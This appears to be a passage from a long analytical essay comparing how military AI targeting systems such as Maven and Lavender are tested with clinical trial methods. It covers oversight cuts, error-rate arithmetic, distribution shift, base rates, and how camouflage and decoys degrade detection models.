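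Yet the manual sets no common pass mark, because each programme defines its own required performance. It does not require a control group of operators doing the same job without the model, so a system could pass even if no one knows whether it works better than the existing method. Its examples of poor safety are accidents and mistakes that cause "unnecessary harm to users, equipment, or other systems". The list omits civilians, though testers may consider them under other rules that the manual invokes. The manual also excludes generative AI until test methods mature, so it does not cover the large language models now used in Maven.

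High scores can also be a poor guide to usefulness. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures may not correspond directly to a system's performance in operations. Similarly, the arrhythmia drugs improved patients' heart tracings but increased deaths.

Independence can also make testing harder. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues that many methods researchers have devised for testing AI do not suit the Pentagon, because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. Testers may then lack the model, its training data or the knowledge needed to examine it. The manual tries to solve this by having test organisations help write contracts that provide access to all three.

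Weapons that select and engage targets themselves also fall under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09*. Its 2023 version requires realistic testing, including against an adversary who adapts, and a review by senior officials before development and again before use. As Breaking Defense pointed out, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of that review in cases of urgent military need. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons it has reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can hardly judge how strictly officials apply the directive.

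In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole chain of software from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would matter for advisory systems such as Maven. The US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) feared that a hasty revision might shorten testing, and asked the Pentagon how it would limit that risk.

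### The Pentagon's test office since 2025

These rules depend on someone with the staff and authority to enforce them. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to judge independently whether new weapons work. The office wrote the 2024 manual, and programmes on its oversight list need its approval to depart from the manual.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The number later rose to 45. Tables in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, show that the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173 within a year. In the four years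 before that, the list had never fallen below 237. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged with others or ended, so the drop is not an exact measure of lost scrutiny.

The effects on AI are harder to trace. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office lost its directorate for emerging technologies, while new units for cyber and space grew faster than most others. The office oversees only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast track to the field, and its staff told GAO that the armed services could use that route to avoid testing. Staff also said they now had to assess weapons outside their expertise. GAO found a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

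Hegseth has said that the Pentagon intends to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce risk in operations. He has a point, because soldiers can die waiting for a weapon that works. London makes a similar complaint about demands for explanation, but he also insisted on careful trials. Delivering a weapon early saves lives only if it works, and the test office exists to find that out.

The public can now see less of what the office finds. On 30 July 2026 it removed the links to 25 years of annual reports. The Pentagon said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government oversight, found the files still on the same website in mid-August and republished them. It argues that removing the links appears to break federal law, which requires an unclassified report. According to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight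 concerns* (2026), congressional critics have asked for the reports back.

Secrecy is easier to justify in military testing than in medicine. An enemy who learns that a detector fails on netted vehicles will buy nets, whereas publishing a mammography model's blind spots doesn't make tumours harder to detect. This justifies hiding particular weaknesses from the public, but not from weapons reviewers or commanders. An overall error rate would often be of little use to an enemy.

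### The public figures for Lavender and Maven

The most detailed public account of checking a model that marks people for attack is about Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, a +972 Magazine investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected, according to a passage that iSideWith reposted. They concluded that the system was 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas, and the army then authorised its sweeping use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

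IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorist operatives. According to the AI Incident Database, the military also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* noted that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes, they have no access to the systems.

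If both reported figures are right, the number of people wrongly marked is

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700.

The figure of 37,000 is an estimate of how many people were marked, not how many were killed. Some of those marked may never have been attacked, and the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on marked people.

A random sample can give a fair estimate of the error rate on the list it came from. The exact size of this one is not public, but if it was 300, the margin of error would be

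1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 3.4 percentage points,

so the true rate could reasonably lie anywhere from 6.6% to 13.4%, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 people. A bigger sample would narrow that range. It would do nothing about the other difficulties.

The most serious of these is the ground truth. Lavender's checkers had no equivalent of a biopsy and presumably relied on intelligence files, perhaps the same ones the model had used. Suppose 20% of the marked people had no link to Hamas, and the checkers wrongly confirmed half of them because the files were misleading. The checkers would have reported 90% accuracy, even though 7,400 people were on the list by mistake. A stronger check would give the checkers a mix of marked and unmarked people without saying which were which, and have them use sources the model had not seen.

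The sample also came only from people whom the system had selected, so it could not show how many militants the system missed. It described the list as it stood that day, and if officers later lowered the threshold to get more names, the added names would tend to be weaker cases and the old figure would no longer apply. A link to Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since Hamas governed Gaza and employed civilians.

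The same result looks far more impressive when expressed as specificity. Gaza has about 2.2 million people, and perhaps 2.1 million of them are not militants. If the system scored all of them, 3,700 wrong marks would mean a specificity of 99.8%. At the 98.5% specificity that MASAI achieved in a screening clinic, the system would have wrongly listed about 31,500 people.

The best-known figures for Maven come from Katrina Manson, who wrote about it for Bloomberg in February 2024. She reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's software managed closer to 60%, and less than 30% in snow. These figures compare the model with people doing the same job, but they leave out how many pictures each side saw and how often each mistook something else for a tank. A detector that finds 60 tanks in 100 and never mistakes a bus for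 one is much safer for civilians than a detector that finds 84 but also marks ten buses as tanks. The figures also don't show how well soldiers did with the software's help, which is what MASAI measured for radiologists. Developers have had nearly three years to improve the models since then, so the 60% figure may be out of date.

Manson's newer figures measure volume. She told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people's ability to cross-check them is eroding. At a hypothetical, constant error rate of 5%, the number of wrong targets would rise from 50 to 250 a day, and analysts would have to catch 200 more each day to keep the harm from increasing. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* finds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

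The answers to the six questions differ widely.

| | Good drug trial | MASAI | Outside test of Epic's model | Test under the US manual | Lavender check, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What testers measured | Patients' outcomes | Interval cancers | Whether alerts matched cases of sepsis | Performance in realistic missions, plus precision and recall | Links to Hamas |
| On whom or what | Patients with the illness | 105,934 women | 38,455 hospital stays | Users, equipment, simulations and stored data | Several hundred marked people |
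| Against what | Placebo or existing treatment | Two radiologists | Doctors' timely use of antibiotics, in part | The programme's own requirements | No comparison reported |
| Source of right answers | Examinations, tests and deaths | Biopsies and follow-up | Fixed criteria applied to records | Labelled data and targets that testers placed | Intelligence staff |
| Who checked | The FDA | University researchers | Researchers outside Epic | Military test agencies, and DOT&E for listed programmes | The army that used it |
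| Who can read the results | Mostly anyone | Anyone | Anyone | Mainly officials | The army; the public has only unnamed officers' accounts |

The reported check on Lavender is weakest in the rows on comparison and right answers, and more openness alone would not have fixed those weaknesses. Outsiders could have criticised the sample if it had been published, but they would still have needed a better way to establish who the people Lavender had marked were.

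### Why a randomised trial of lethal targeting is hardly possible

In principle, an army could copy MASAI's design. It would randomly assign each potential target to a team that uses the model or one that doesn't, then count how often each team attacked the wrong person or building.

Such a trial would have to be enormous. Suppose that teams without the model choose wrongly in 5% of strikes and teams with it in 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of significance, each group would need about

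(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 6,700 strikes.

That is about 13,500 in total, slightly more than the number of targets US forces struck in 38 days of the war with Iran. Investigators would then have to establish who or what was at each site, often in territory the enemy controls.

The groups would also affect each other. If the team with the model destroys a radar station, the other team's next attack becomes easier, whereas one woman's mammogram does not change another woman's cancer. The enemy may move its forces or change its methods in response to either team, so results from the first month might not apply to the third.

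The law is also an obstacle to a randomised trial, because the rule on precautions applies to every attack. Doctors may randomise patients when they honestly do not know which treatment is better, and a commander might claim the same uncertainty about the model. But once she had reason to think that one team was making more mistakes, she could hardly keep assigning attacks to it to complete the sample. The people most at risk from the trial would also not have consented to it.

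Armies can still run randomised trials in settings where nobody would be killed. Testers could give analysts the same recorded scenes, decide by lot who sees the model's labels, and compare the errors of the two groups. They could do the same with whole teams in an exercise that uses real buses and simulated missiles. Such a trial would show whether the model helps or misleads the people who use it, which testers can't learn from a held-out score or the Bloomberg figures.

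### Substitutes for a trial

Testers on a live range know the ground truth better than most doctors do, because they put the targets there. They can park a lorry under a net and a bus beside a launcher, then see what the model marks. *Commoditizing AI/ML Models* (Fairfield, Hyde and McCormick, 2024) describes army work on AI models that combined drone flights at a training area in Germany with simulation of model quality. Ranges are expensive, however, and a test might include only a few dozen vehicles. By the rule of three described earlier, even 60 error-free trials would be compatible with an error rate of 5%. Soldiers playing civilians may also behave differently from real civilians.

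Simulation lets testers run far more trials than a real range allows, such as a thousand arrangements of vehicles, crowds and smoke on one street. The US manual recommends it for rare and dangerous conditions, and in December 2025 GAO urged the Pentagon to make more use of digital twins, which are detailed computer replicas of a system. But a neural network may respond to a texture or shadow that the simulation draws slightly wrongly, and testers who don't know what the network relies on can't be sure which details the simulation has to get right. They therefore need to run some of the same scenes on a real range and compare the results, which is one reason an opaque model costs more to test than one that people can interpret.

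Replaying past cases uses real data and puts nobody at risk, but it may not predict how much a system will help in practice. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran a network on the earlier scans of 429 women who later developed interval cancers. They estimated that it could have helped radiologists find 83 of those cancers, or 19%, at screening. Five years later, the MASAI trial's final results showed a 12% fall in interval cancers that might have been chance. The comparison is rough, because MASAI also replaced most double reading with single reading. But the replay estimate depends on the assumption that radiologists would have acted on the network's correct marks, which only a trial can test.

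Military replay tests have a harder problem with their records. An army can run a new detector on last year's drone video, but most of the places anyone investigated closely were ones that looked suspicious at the time. If analysts overlooked a kind of launcher, or regularly mistook a kind of farm building for one, the records will list those mistakes as correct answers, and the detector will score higher for repeating them than for identifying the objects correctly.

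The remaining method is to run the model on live data without letting anybody act on its output. A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD came close to this. Radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's conclusions, and a panel then discussed any scan that the radiologists or the AI had flagged, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. An army could have a model nominate targets for several months while staff worked as usual without seeing its nominations, then compare the two lists.

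Silent running tests the model in the actual war, with its weather, sensors and enemy, before the model can harm anyone. It cannot show whether operators would trust the model too much once they could see its output. The cases where the model's list and the analysts' list disagree matter most, and they are also the hardest to score. Doctors could examine the woman again when the Swedish panel disagreed with the software, but checking a house that a silent model marked and the analysts ignored requires finding out who lives there.

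## Whether test results will hold in new conditions and against an adversary

An army that runs a model silently for three months learns how the model performs in that place, in that season and against that enemy. By the time officers are allowed to act on its nominations, the army may have moved from farmland into a town, and the enemy may have changed how it hides its launchers. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* when the data a model receives in use differ from the data they used to build and test it. Doctors face a similar problem when they give a drug to patients who differ from the people in the trial.

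### What knowledge of a mechanism adds

In 1999 a trial called RALES found that the drug spironolactone cut deaths among people with severe heart failure by 30%. The drug also makes the kidneys retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. The investigators had left out patients with poor kidney function and regularly tested everyone else's blood. Doctors in Ontario then prescribed the drug far more widely. In 2004 David Juurlink and colleagues reported that, among older patients recently hospitalized for heart failure, admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001, and associated deaths rose from 0.3 to 2 per 1,000.

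The trial was sound, but its result did not apply to all of these patients. They differed from the trial's participants in many ways, and the trial's statistics could not show which differences were dangerous. A doctor who knew what spironolactone does to the kidneys could have predicted that poor kidney function would matter and that living in Canada would not.

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that to establish a cause, scientists need both statistics showing that the effect is more common when the supposed cause is present and evidence of a mechanism linking the two. Lithium looks like a counterexample, because doctors accept that it works without knowing how. Defenders of the thesis answer that it requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not a full description of it.

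Any opaque detector meets this weaker requirement, because something in its network must link the picture to the label. But testers need to know whether the label depends on the vehicle or on the ground around it, because that affects where the model will keep working.

Daniel Steel, another philosopher, addressed a problem with extrapolation in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). To be sure that a result from one group applies to another, researchers must know that the groups are alike in the relevant ways, but if they knew that much about the second group, they might not need the first. Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the mechanism at which the groups are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a mould poison, causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, because mice have an enzyme that quickly neutralises the poison's harmful product. Human livers are more like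 those of rats at this stage, so toxicologists can predict that aflatoxin is dangerous to people without testing it on them.

Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson objected in 2013 that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, that it may not apply outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms sometimes behave paradoxically. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats and killed heart patients are an example of what can go wrong. But the cardiologists who prescribed them had used a theory in place of a trial. A theory is much safer as a guide to what to test next, because a wrong guess usually leads only to an unnecessary test. A theory used this way can still do harm if testers leave out a condition because the theory implies that it doesn't matter.

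### Why battlefields vary more than bodies

Extrapolation works fairly well in medicine because human bodies have so much in common. Lithium is toxic at about the same blood levels in Denmark and Australia, and those levels have changed little since Schou's day. Doctors know most of the exceptions, such as elderly patients and those with kidney disease, and can check for them.

Diagnostic models benefit less from this constancy, because their inputs also depend on scanners, record systems and hospital routines. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the mix of patients, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021.

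A targeting model has the same problem, but worse. A vehicle's appearance changes with snow, dust, leaves, the time of day, the height of the drone and the make of its camera. An army may also fight in a country where it has never collected images.

With some weapons, engineers can predict which changes in conditions will matter. The first Sidewinder missiles, in the 1950s, steered towards heat. Engineers knew this, so even without testing the missiles under every possible sky, they could warn pilots that one might steer towards the sun. They cannot derive such a warning from the weights of a neural network.

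The cost of not knowing grows quickly. Suppose a detector must work in five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, at four times of day, with three sensors and from four angles. That makes

5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 960 combinations.

By the rule of three, testers need about 300 trials without an error to show that the error rate in any one combination is below 1%. Testing every combination would therefore take 288,000 trials. If testers had good reason to believe the weather made no difference, they would need only a quarter as many. Knowing even roughly what a model responds to can thus save a lot of testing.

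Testers can reduce the work by pooling conditions and sampling the combinations, but they may then miss the one that matters. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which developers train a weapon on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe, adjusting it after each round. The adjustments could improve its European scores while making it worse in the tropics, where nobody has tested it. The scenario is hypothetical, but developers who repeatedly tune any model to one test setting run this risk.

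### The Air Force trial and later results

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90%. Simpson blamed the training data.

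The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, so the published account doesn't show how much each contributed to the failure, although people usually attribute it to the new angle. Simpson did not say how many images there were. The program is also at least five years old, so it is a useful warning but poor evidence about current models.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, November 2026) isolates the effect of viewing angle. Shaya trained a modern network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images. At angles included in its training, the network was right 83% to 89% of the time. Its average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees. Guessing would be right 2.5% of the time. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help, though Shaya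 did not test whether a much larger set would.

Shaya also looked at what the network relied on. The network scored 99% on a set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle, which researchers have used as a standard test for more than 25 years. Shaya then blanked out the centre of every image, including the whole vehicle, and trained the network on the strip of ground that remained. It still scored 73%, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer set of 40 vehicles, it scored 63% with the vehicles blanked out.

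The hypothetical detector that learned to recognise camouflage nets had the same fault. When Shaya tested the radar network on new scenes, its accuracy fell from 97% to 23%. A version given only the vehicle's part of each image scored 31%, so the background was lowering the network's accuracy in new places. A larger model, which its developers had trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

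These percentages would be too pessimistic for many military tasks. Telling 40 vehicles apart, many of them similar cars and vans, is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, and an army may have far more data. But the method is useful even if the percentages differ. Shaya found that the background mattered without interpreting any weights, and the check took only two extra training runs. The check gives testers the kind of knowledge Steel wants, because it identifies a stage at which a new place is likely to make a difference.

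A related experiment shows how a model may misidentify equipment it has not seen from a given direction. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types at a new angle, but left out the other ten. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised the missing types only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when it had no images of any type at that angle. It labelled about nine in ten pictures of the missing types as one of the 30 types it had seen there, while performing fairly well on those 30. As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests that software refer an image to an analyst if the nearest training angle is too far away, which is possible because the angle is always known.

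Results with ordinary cameras are similar. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on 80 videos of soldiers and vehicles in France and Norway. The best detector reached an average precision of nearly 30%. This measure combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so it is not the share of objects found. Further training on civilian drone footage improved results on aerial videos and worsened them on ground videos, but all the aerial videos came from France and all the ground videos from Norway, so location may explain part of the difference. None of the detectors had been trained on military footage, and the researchers conclude that such training is still essential. The study is evidence against buying a civilian detector for military use,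 but it does not show how well a purpose-built one would perform.

Retraining can improve a model quickly. Defense One (2017) reported that when American analysts first used AI on drone video in the Middle East, it correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60% of the time. Just over a week and several software updates later, it was right about 80% of the time. The improvement depended on analysts noticing the mistakes.

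### Whether a model can report its own failure

An unreliable model would be less dangerous if its confidence fell in unfamiliar conditions. The missile program in the Air Force test did the opposite. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) similarly finds that a common family of methods for estimating a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs tends to overestimate that accuracy when conditions change. The paper proposes a better estimate, which compares the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. That mix may be out of date in a war, so the method would need testing in wartime conditions.

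Other software looks for changes in the incoming images and raises a warning. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies this approach for aerial pictures, including how long the warning takes. A warning that the scene looks unusual gives an operator a reason to check the labels or stop, though the labels may still be correct.

Explanations may not help when test results fail to hold in new conditions. *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (Lindelauf and Meerveld, 2025) argues that armed forces should understand their models better, but notes that explanations of target recognition often get worse when the data change. A commander would then have the least reliable explanation when she most needed it. This is another reason to do the explanatory work beforehand, as Shaya did, and to give the commander a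 plain list of unsafe angles and terrains.

The correct label for a building can change even when the building looks the same from above. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school in Minab stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. A model trained on accurate labels from 2012 could have learned that the building was military, and it would have been wrong about the same building a few years later. No test on the old labels would catch this mistake, though nobody has shown that a model made it in Minab.

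### The same model where combatants are rare

The proportion of combatants can also change while everything in the pictures looks the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this *label shift*. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and an army uses it to scan 10,000 people near a front line that most civilians have fled. Later the army uses it in a town where civilians have returned.

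| | Front line: 20% are combatants | Town: 1% are combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Civilians flagged | 80 of 8,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1,800 ÷ 1,880 ≈ 96% | 90 ÷ 189 ≈ 48% |

The model makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates in both places, but one flag in 24 is wrong at the front and more than half are wrong in the town. An officer who had learned to trust its flags at the front would trust them too much in the town.

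Statisticians often do this calculation with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a person is a combatant by

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.90 ÷ 0.01 = 90.

At the front, a flag raises the odds that a person is a combatant from 1:4 to 22.5:1. In the town, it raises them from 1:99 to only about 0.9:1. With this model, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one person in 91 is a combatant.

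To reach 96% in the town, the model would need a specificity of about 99.96%, which means wrongly flagging only about one civilian in 2,500. To support that figure with 95% confidence, testers would have to show the model roughly 7,400 civilians without a false alarm. A test with 500 civilians could not distinguish a model good enough for the town from one good enough only for the front.

An army can foresee this problem without understanding the network. If it knows the base rate, it can quickly work out the new figure, and it can raise the threshold or require more evidence before an attack. Doctors often know roughly how common a disease is, because cancer registries and health surveys count cases. An army entering a town has no data as good and must estimate the number of combatants from intelligence. If it bases that estimate on the model's own flags, it will count false alarms as combatants.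 In the town above, the model flags 189 people, nearly twice the true number of combatants.

### An enemy who learns what the model looks for

An enemy can study a targeting model's successes and mistakes and then change the inputs the model receives. Weather and terrain also change, but not in response to the model, just as a tumour does not change shape in response to a hospital's new software.

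Some people also have reason to deceive medical software. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues found that altered images could fool programs that read eye scans, chest X-rays and pictures of moles, and warned that people might use such images for insurance fraud. But only a small share of people in the health system want to cheat an insurer, whereas in war every competent enemy wants to defeat the targeting model.

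The difference affects what an average test score is worth. Suppose a model makes errors in 0.5% of cases in 99 situations out of 100, and in 50% of cases in the remaining one. If all the situations are equally common, its error rate is

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 1%.

An enemy who discovers the bad situation can create it repeatedly, pushing the error rate towards 50%. Wood's defence of opaque weapons accepts that operators cannot know how often each situation will arise. But an enemy decides how often, and will choose the situation that the operators understand least.

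Testers who follow the US manual already attack a model before it enters service, as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommended to the Air Force. A test team has months and the enemy may have years, but the team has the advantage of access to the model. An army can also keep its model secret, though each strike gives the enemy a clue about what the model recognises.

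An enemy can use decoys without any access to the model. Suppose an area contains ten missile launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks. The model finds 90% of the launchers and mistakes 0.2% of the trucks for launchers. The enemy then adds 40 dummy launchers, and the model mistakes 70% of them for real ones.

| | Number present | Share marked as launchers | Marked before the decoys | Marked after the decoys |
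|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 10 | 90% | 9 | 9 |
| Civilian trucks | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Decoys | 40 | 70% | 0 | 28 |
| Total marked | | | 11 | 39 |
| Share of marks that are right | | | 82% | 23% |

Nobody has altered the model, and it recognises launchers and trucks exactly as well as it did in the tests, but ten decoys would have been enough to make half its marks wrong.

If the engineers responded by raising the threshold, the model might mark only 20% of the decoys but find only 60% of the launchers. It would then mark six launchers, eight decoys and perhaps one truck, so 40% of its marks would be right. The army would waste fewer missiles, but four launchers would survive instead of one.

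An attack on an isolated decoy wastes a missile but hurts nobody. Civilians are in more danger if the decoy stands beside a house, or if the army changes its model in a way that causes it to flag more trucks as suspicious.

### Camouflage and decoys in Ukraine

In late May 2026 Russian bloggers began posting pictures of army trucks with zebra stripes. France 24's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) reports that, according to one blogger, the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone with AI guidance for the last part of its flight, which Ukraine uses against supply convoys. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that a striped truck no longer looks like the pictures engineers used to train the classifier. He expects any one pattern to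 work only briefly, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks. The Russians can then change the stripes.

Neither side has published detection rates, so how well the stripes work is unknown. Another Russian blogger doubted that they would affect modern algorithms. A Ukrainian officer told UNITED24 Media (2026) that they would not stop his side from burning the trucks, though he had reason to say this even if they did work. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, pointed out to France 24 that paint makes no difference to a thermal camera, which detects heat from the engine. A model that uses both thermal and ordinary cameras should therefore be harder to fool, unless the enemy disguises the heat as well.

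Marijan also warns that retraining a model too heavily on one pattern may cause it to mark similar patterns elsewhere, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Suppose that retraining raises the share of civilian trucks the model mistakes for targets from 0.2% to 1%. With 1,000 civilian trucks in the area, the number wrongly marked rises from two to ten, even if the model now finds every striped army truck. Testers therefore need to check an updated model for new false alarms as well as for better detection.

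*VFACamou* (2026) reports that patterned clothing significantly reduced the rate at which several models detected people from drones. Ordinary military camouflage may be enough to make a model misidentify what it has found. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) notes that in close-up pictures, nets or branches generally leave vehicles visible but hide the features that distinguish similar types. A detector could then locate a friendly howitzer correctly but label it as an enemy one.

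Decoys have a longer record in this war. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes Russian drones made of foam or wood that carry a lens to imitate the radar signature of an armed drone. He cites media reports that these make up half of the drones in attacks on Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile can cost several hundred thousand to several million dollars. The drones are evidence that decoys can use up an enemy's defences, but not that decoys can fool a neural network. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, writes that he is proposing an effect on automated classifiers and has not observed one. He adds that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise known fakes.

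More recent decoys include imitations of people. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the Russians were setting up false positions along roads in occupied territory, with mannequins in place of the mobile teams that shoot at drones. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that the mannequins were meant to distract drones with machine vision. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described dummy weapons that the Russians had left in plain view near real equipment they had hidden much better. This is close to the made-up example with 40 dummy launchers, except that the Russians also meant to deceive human drone operators.

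These reports don't show how often decoys succeed, because they describe only the ones that somebody recognised. The attacker may record a successful decoy as a destroyed launcher, and that false record may later enter the next model's training data.

### Fighters who look like civilians

The law of war permits camouflage, dummy weapons and other ruses. Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. Some fighters do this anyway, and others wear ordinary clothes because they have no uniforms. In both cases, an attacker still has a duty to spare civilians.

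Disguise is a harder problem for a model than decoys are. In the earlier example of a town with 10,000 people, 100 of them combatants, the model flagged 90 combatants and 99 civilians. If the combatants then hid their weapons and dressed as farmers, the model might find only 30 of them. It would still flag 99 civilians, so the share of correct flags would fall from 48% to 23%. If the army lowered the threshold until the model found 80 combatants, and specificity dropped to 95% as a result, the model would flag 495 civilians and only 14% of its flags would be correct.

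An army can look for signs other than clothes, such as patterns of movement or phone use, but these change during a war too. Abraham's investigation of Lavender quotes a book by the commander of an Israeli intelligence unit that describes a similar system. The book lists changing phones every few months and moving house often among the signs that might mark someone as a militant. Civilians who flee bombing also move house, lose their phones and borrow other people's. A model that learned these signs in peacetime could therefore flag more and more civilians as the war went on. A militant who knew about the signs could avoid them by keeping the same phone and address.

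The two groups may look alike in every measurement the model receives. If so, neither better training nor an analyst who sees only the same data can separate them. An explanation of the network would not solve this either, though a list of the signs it used would show an officer why those signs had become unreliable. Someone has to obtain different evidence, for instance by watching until a person picks up a weapon, or leave the person alone.

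### Antibiotic resistance as a medical case of adaptation

Drugs sometimes face a target that adapts. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the bacteria that survive it multiply, and eventually the drug may stop working for other people too. The results of a good trial are then out of date, even though the drug and the patients' bodies haven't changed.

Doctors deal with drug resistance by monitoring it and revising their guidance. Since 1986 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has collected gonorrhoea samples from clinics around the country, taking them from the first 25 infected men at each clinic every month. Laboratories grow the bacteria with different amounts of each drug to find how much stops their growth. Health authorities commonly replace a drug as the standard treatment once more than 5% of samples resist it. As resistance to ciprofloxacin and related drugs spread,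 the CDC advised against using them in Hawaii in 2000, in California in 2002, for gay and bisexual men across the country in 2004 and for everyone in 2007.

This system does not depend on knowing how the resistance works, since the laboratory only has to see whether the bacteria grow. But the knowledge helps. Related drugs often act on the same part of the bacterium, so doctors can predict that resistance to one will make the others less effective. Many bacteria resist penicillins by making an enzyme that destroys the drugs. Chemists who knew this combined the penicillin amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, which blocks the enzyme, and made amoxicillin useful again against many of these infections.

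An army could copy much of this. It could collect pictures of new camouflage, measure how often the current model fails on them, withdraw the model where the failure rate is too high and issue a new version. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory reports that Ukrainian forces say they are continually adapting to Russian camouflage, and the American experience in 2017 suggests that updates can be quick. Unlike doctors, engineers can also send the same improvement to every copy of a model overnight.

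Speed is the main difficulty. Resistance to an antibiotic usually takes years to spread through a population, but soldiers can repaint a truck in an afternoon. Suppose a model finds 90% of trucks with a pattern it knows and 30% of those with a new one. The enemy changes the pattern every 30 days, and engineers need ten days to notice the change and retrain the model. Its average detection rate over the month is

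(10 × 30% + 20 × 90%) ÷ 30 = 70%.

If testing the new version takes another ten days, the average falls to 50%. Commanders will therefore want to shorten the tests, and they might be right if missed trucks were the only concern. But the tests are also meant to find new errors, such as mistaking civilian vehicles with logos for targets, and a ten-day delay may be worth it to avoid killing their drivers. In the meantime, the army can go back to human analysts, as a doctor uses a reserve drug, though it may have too few analysts.

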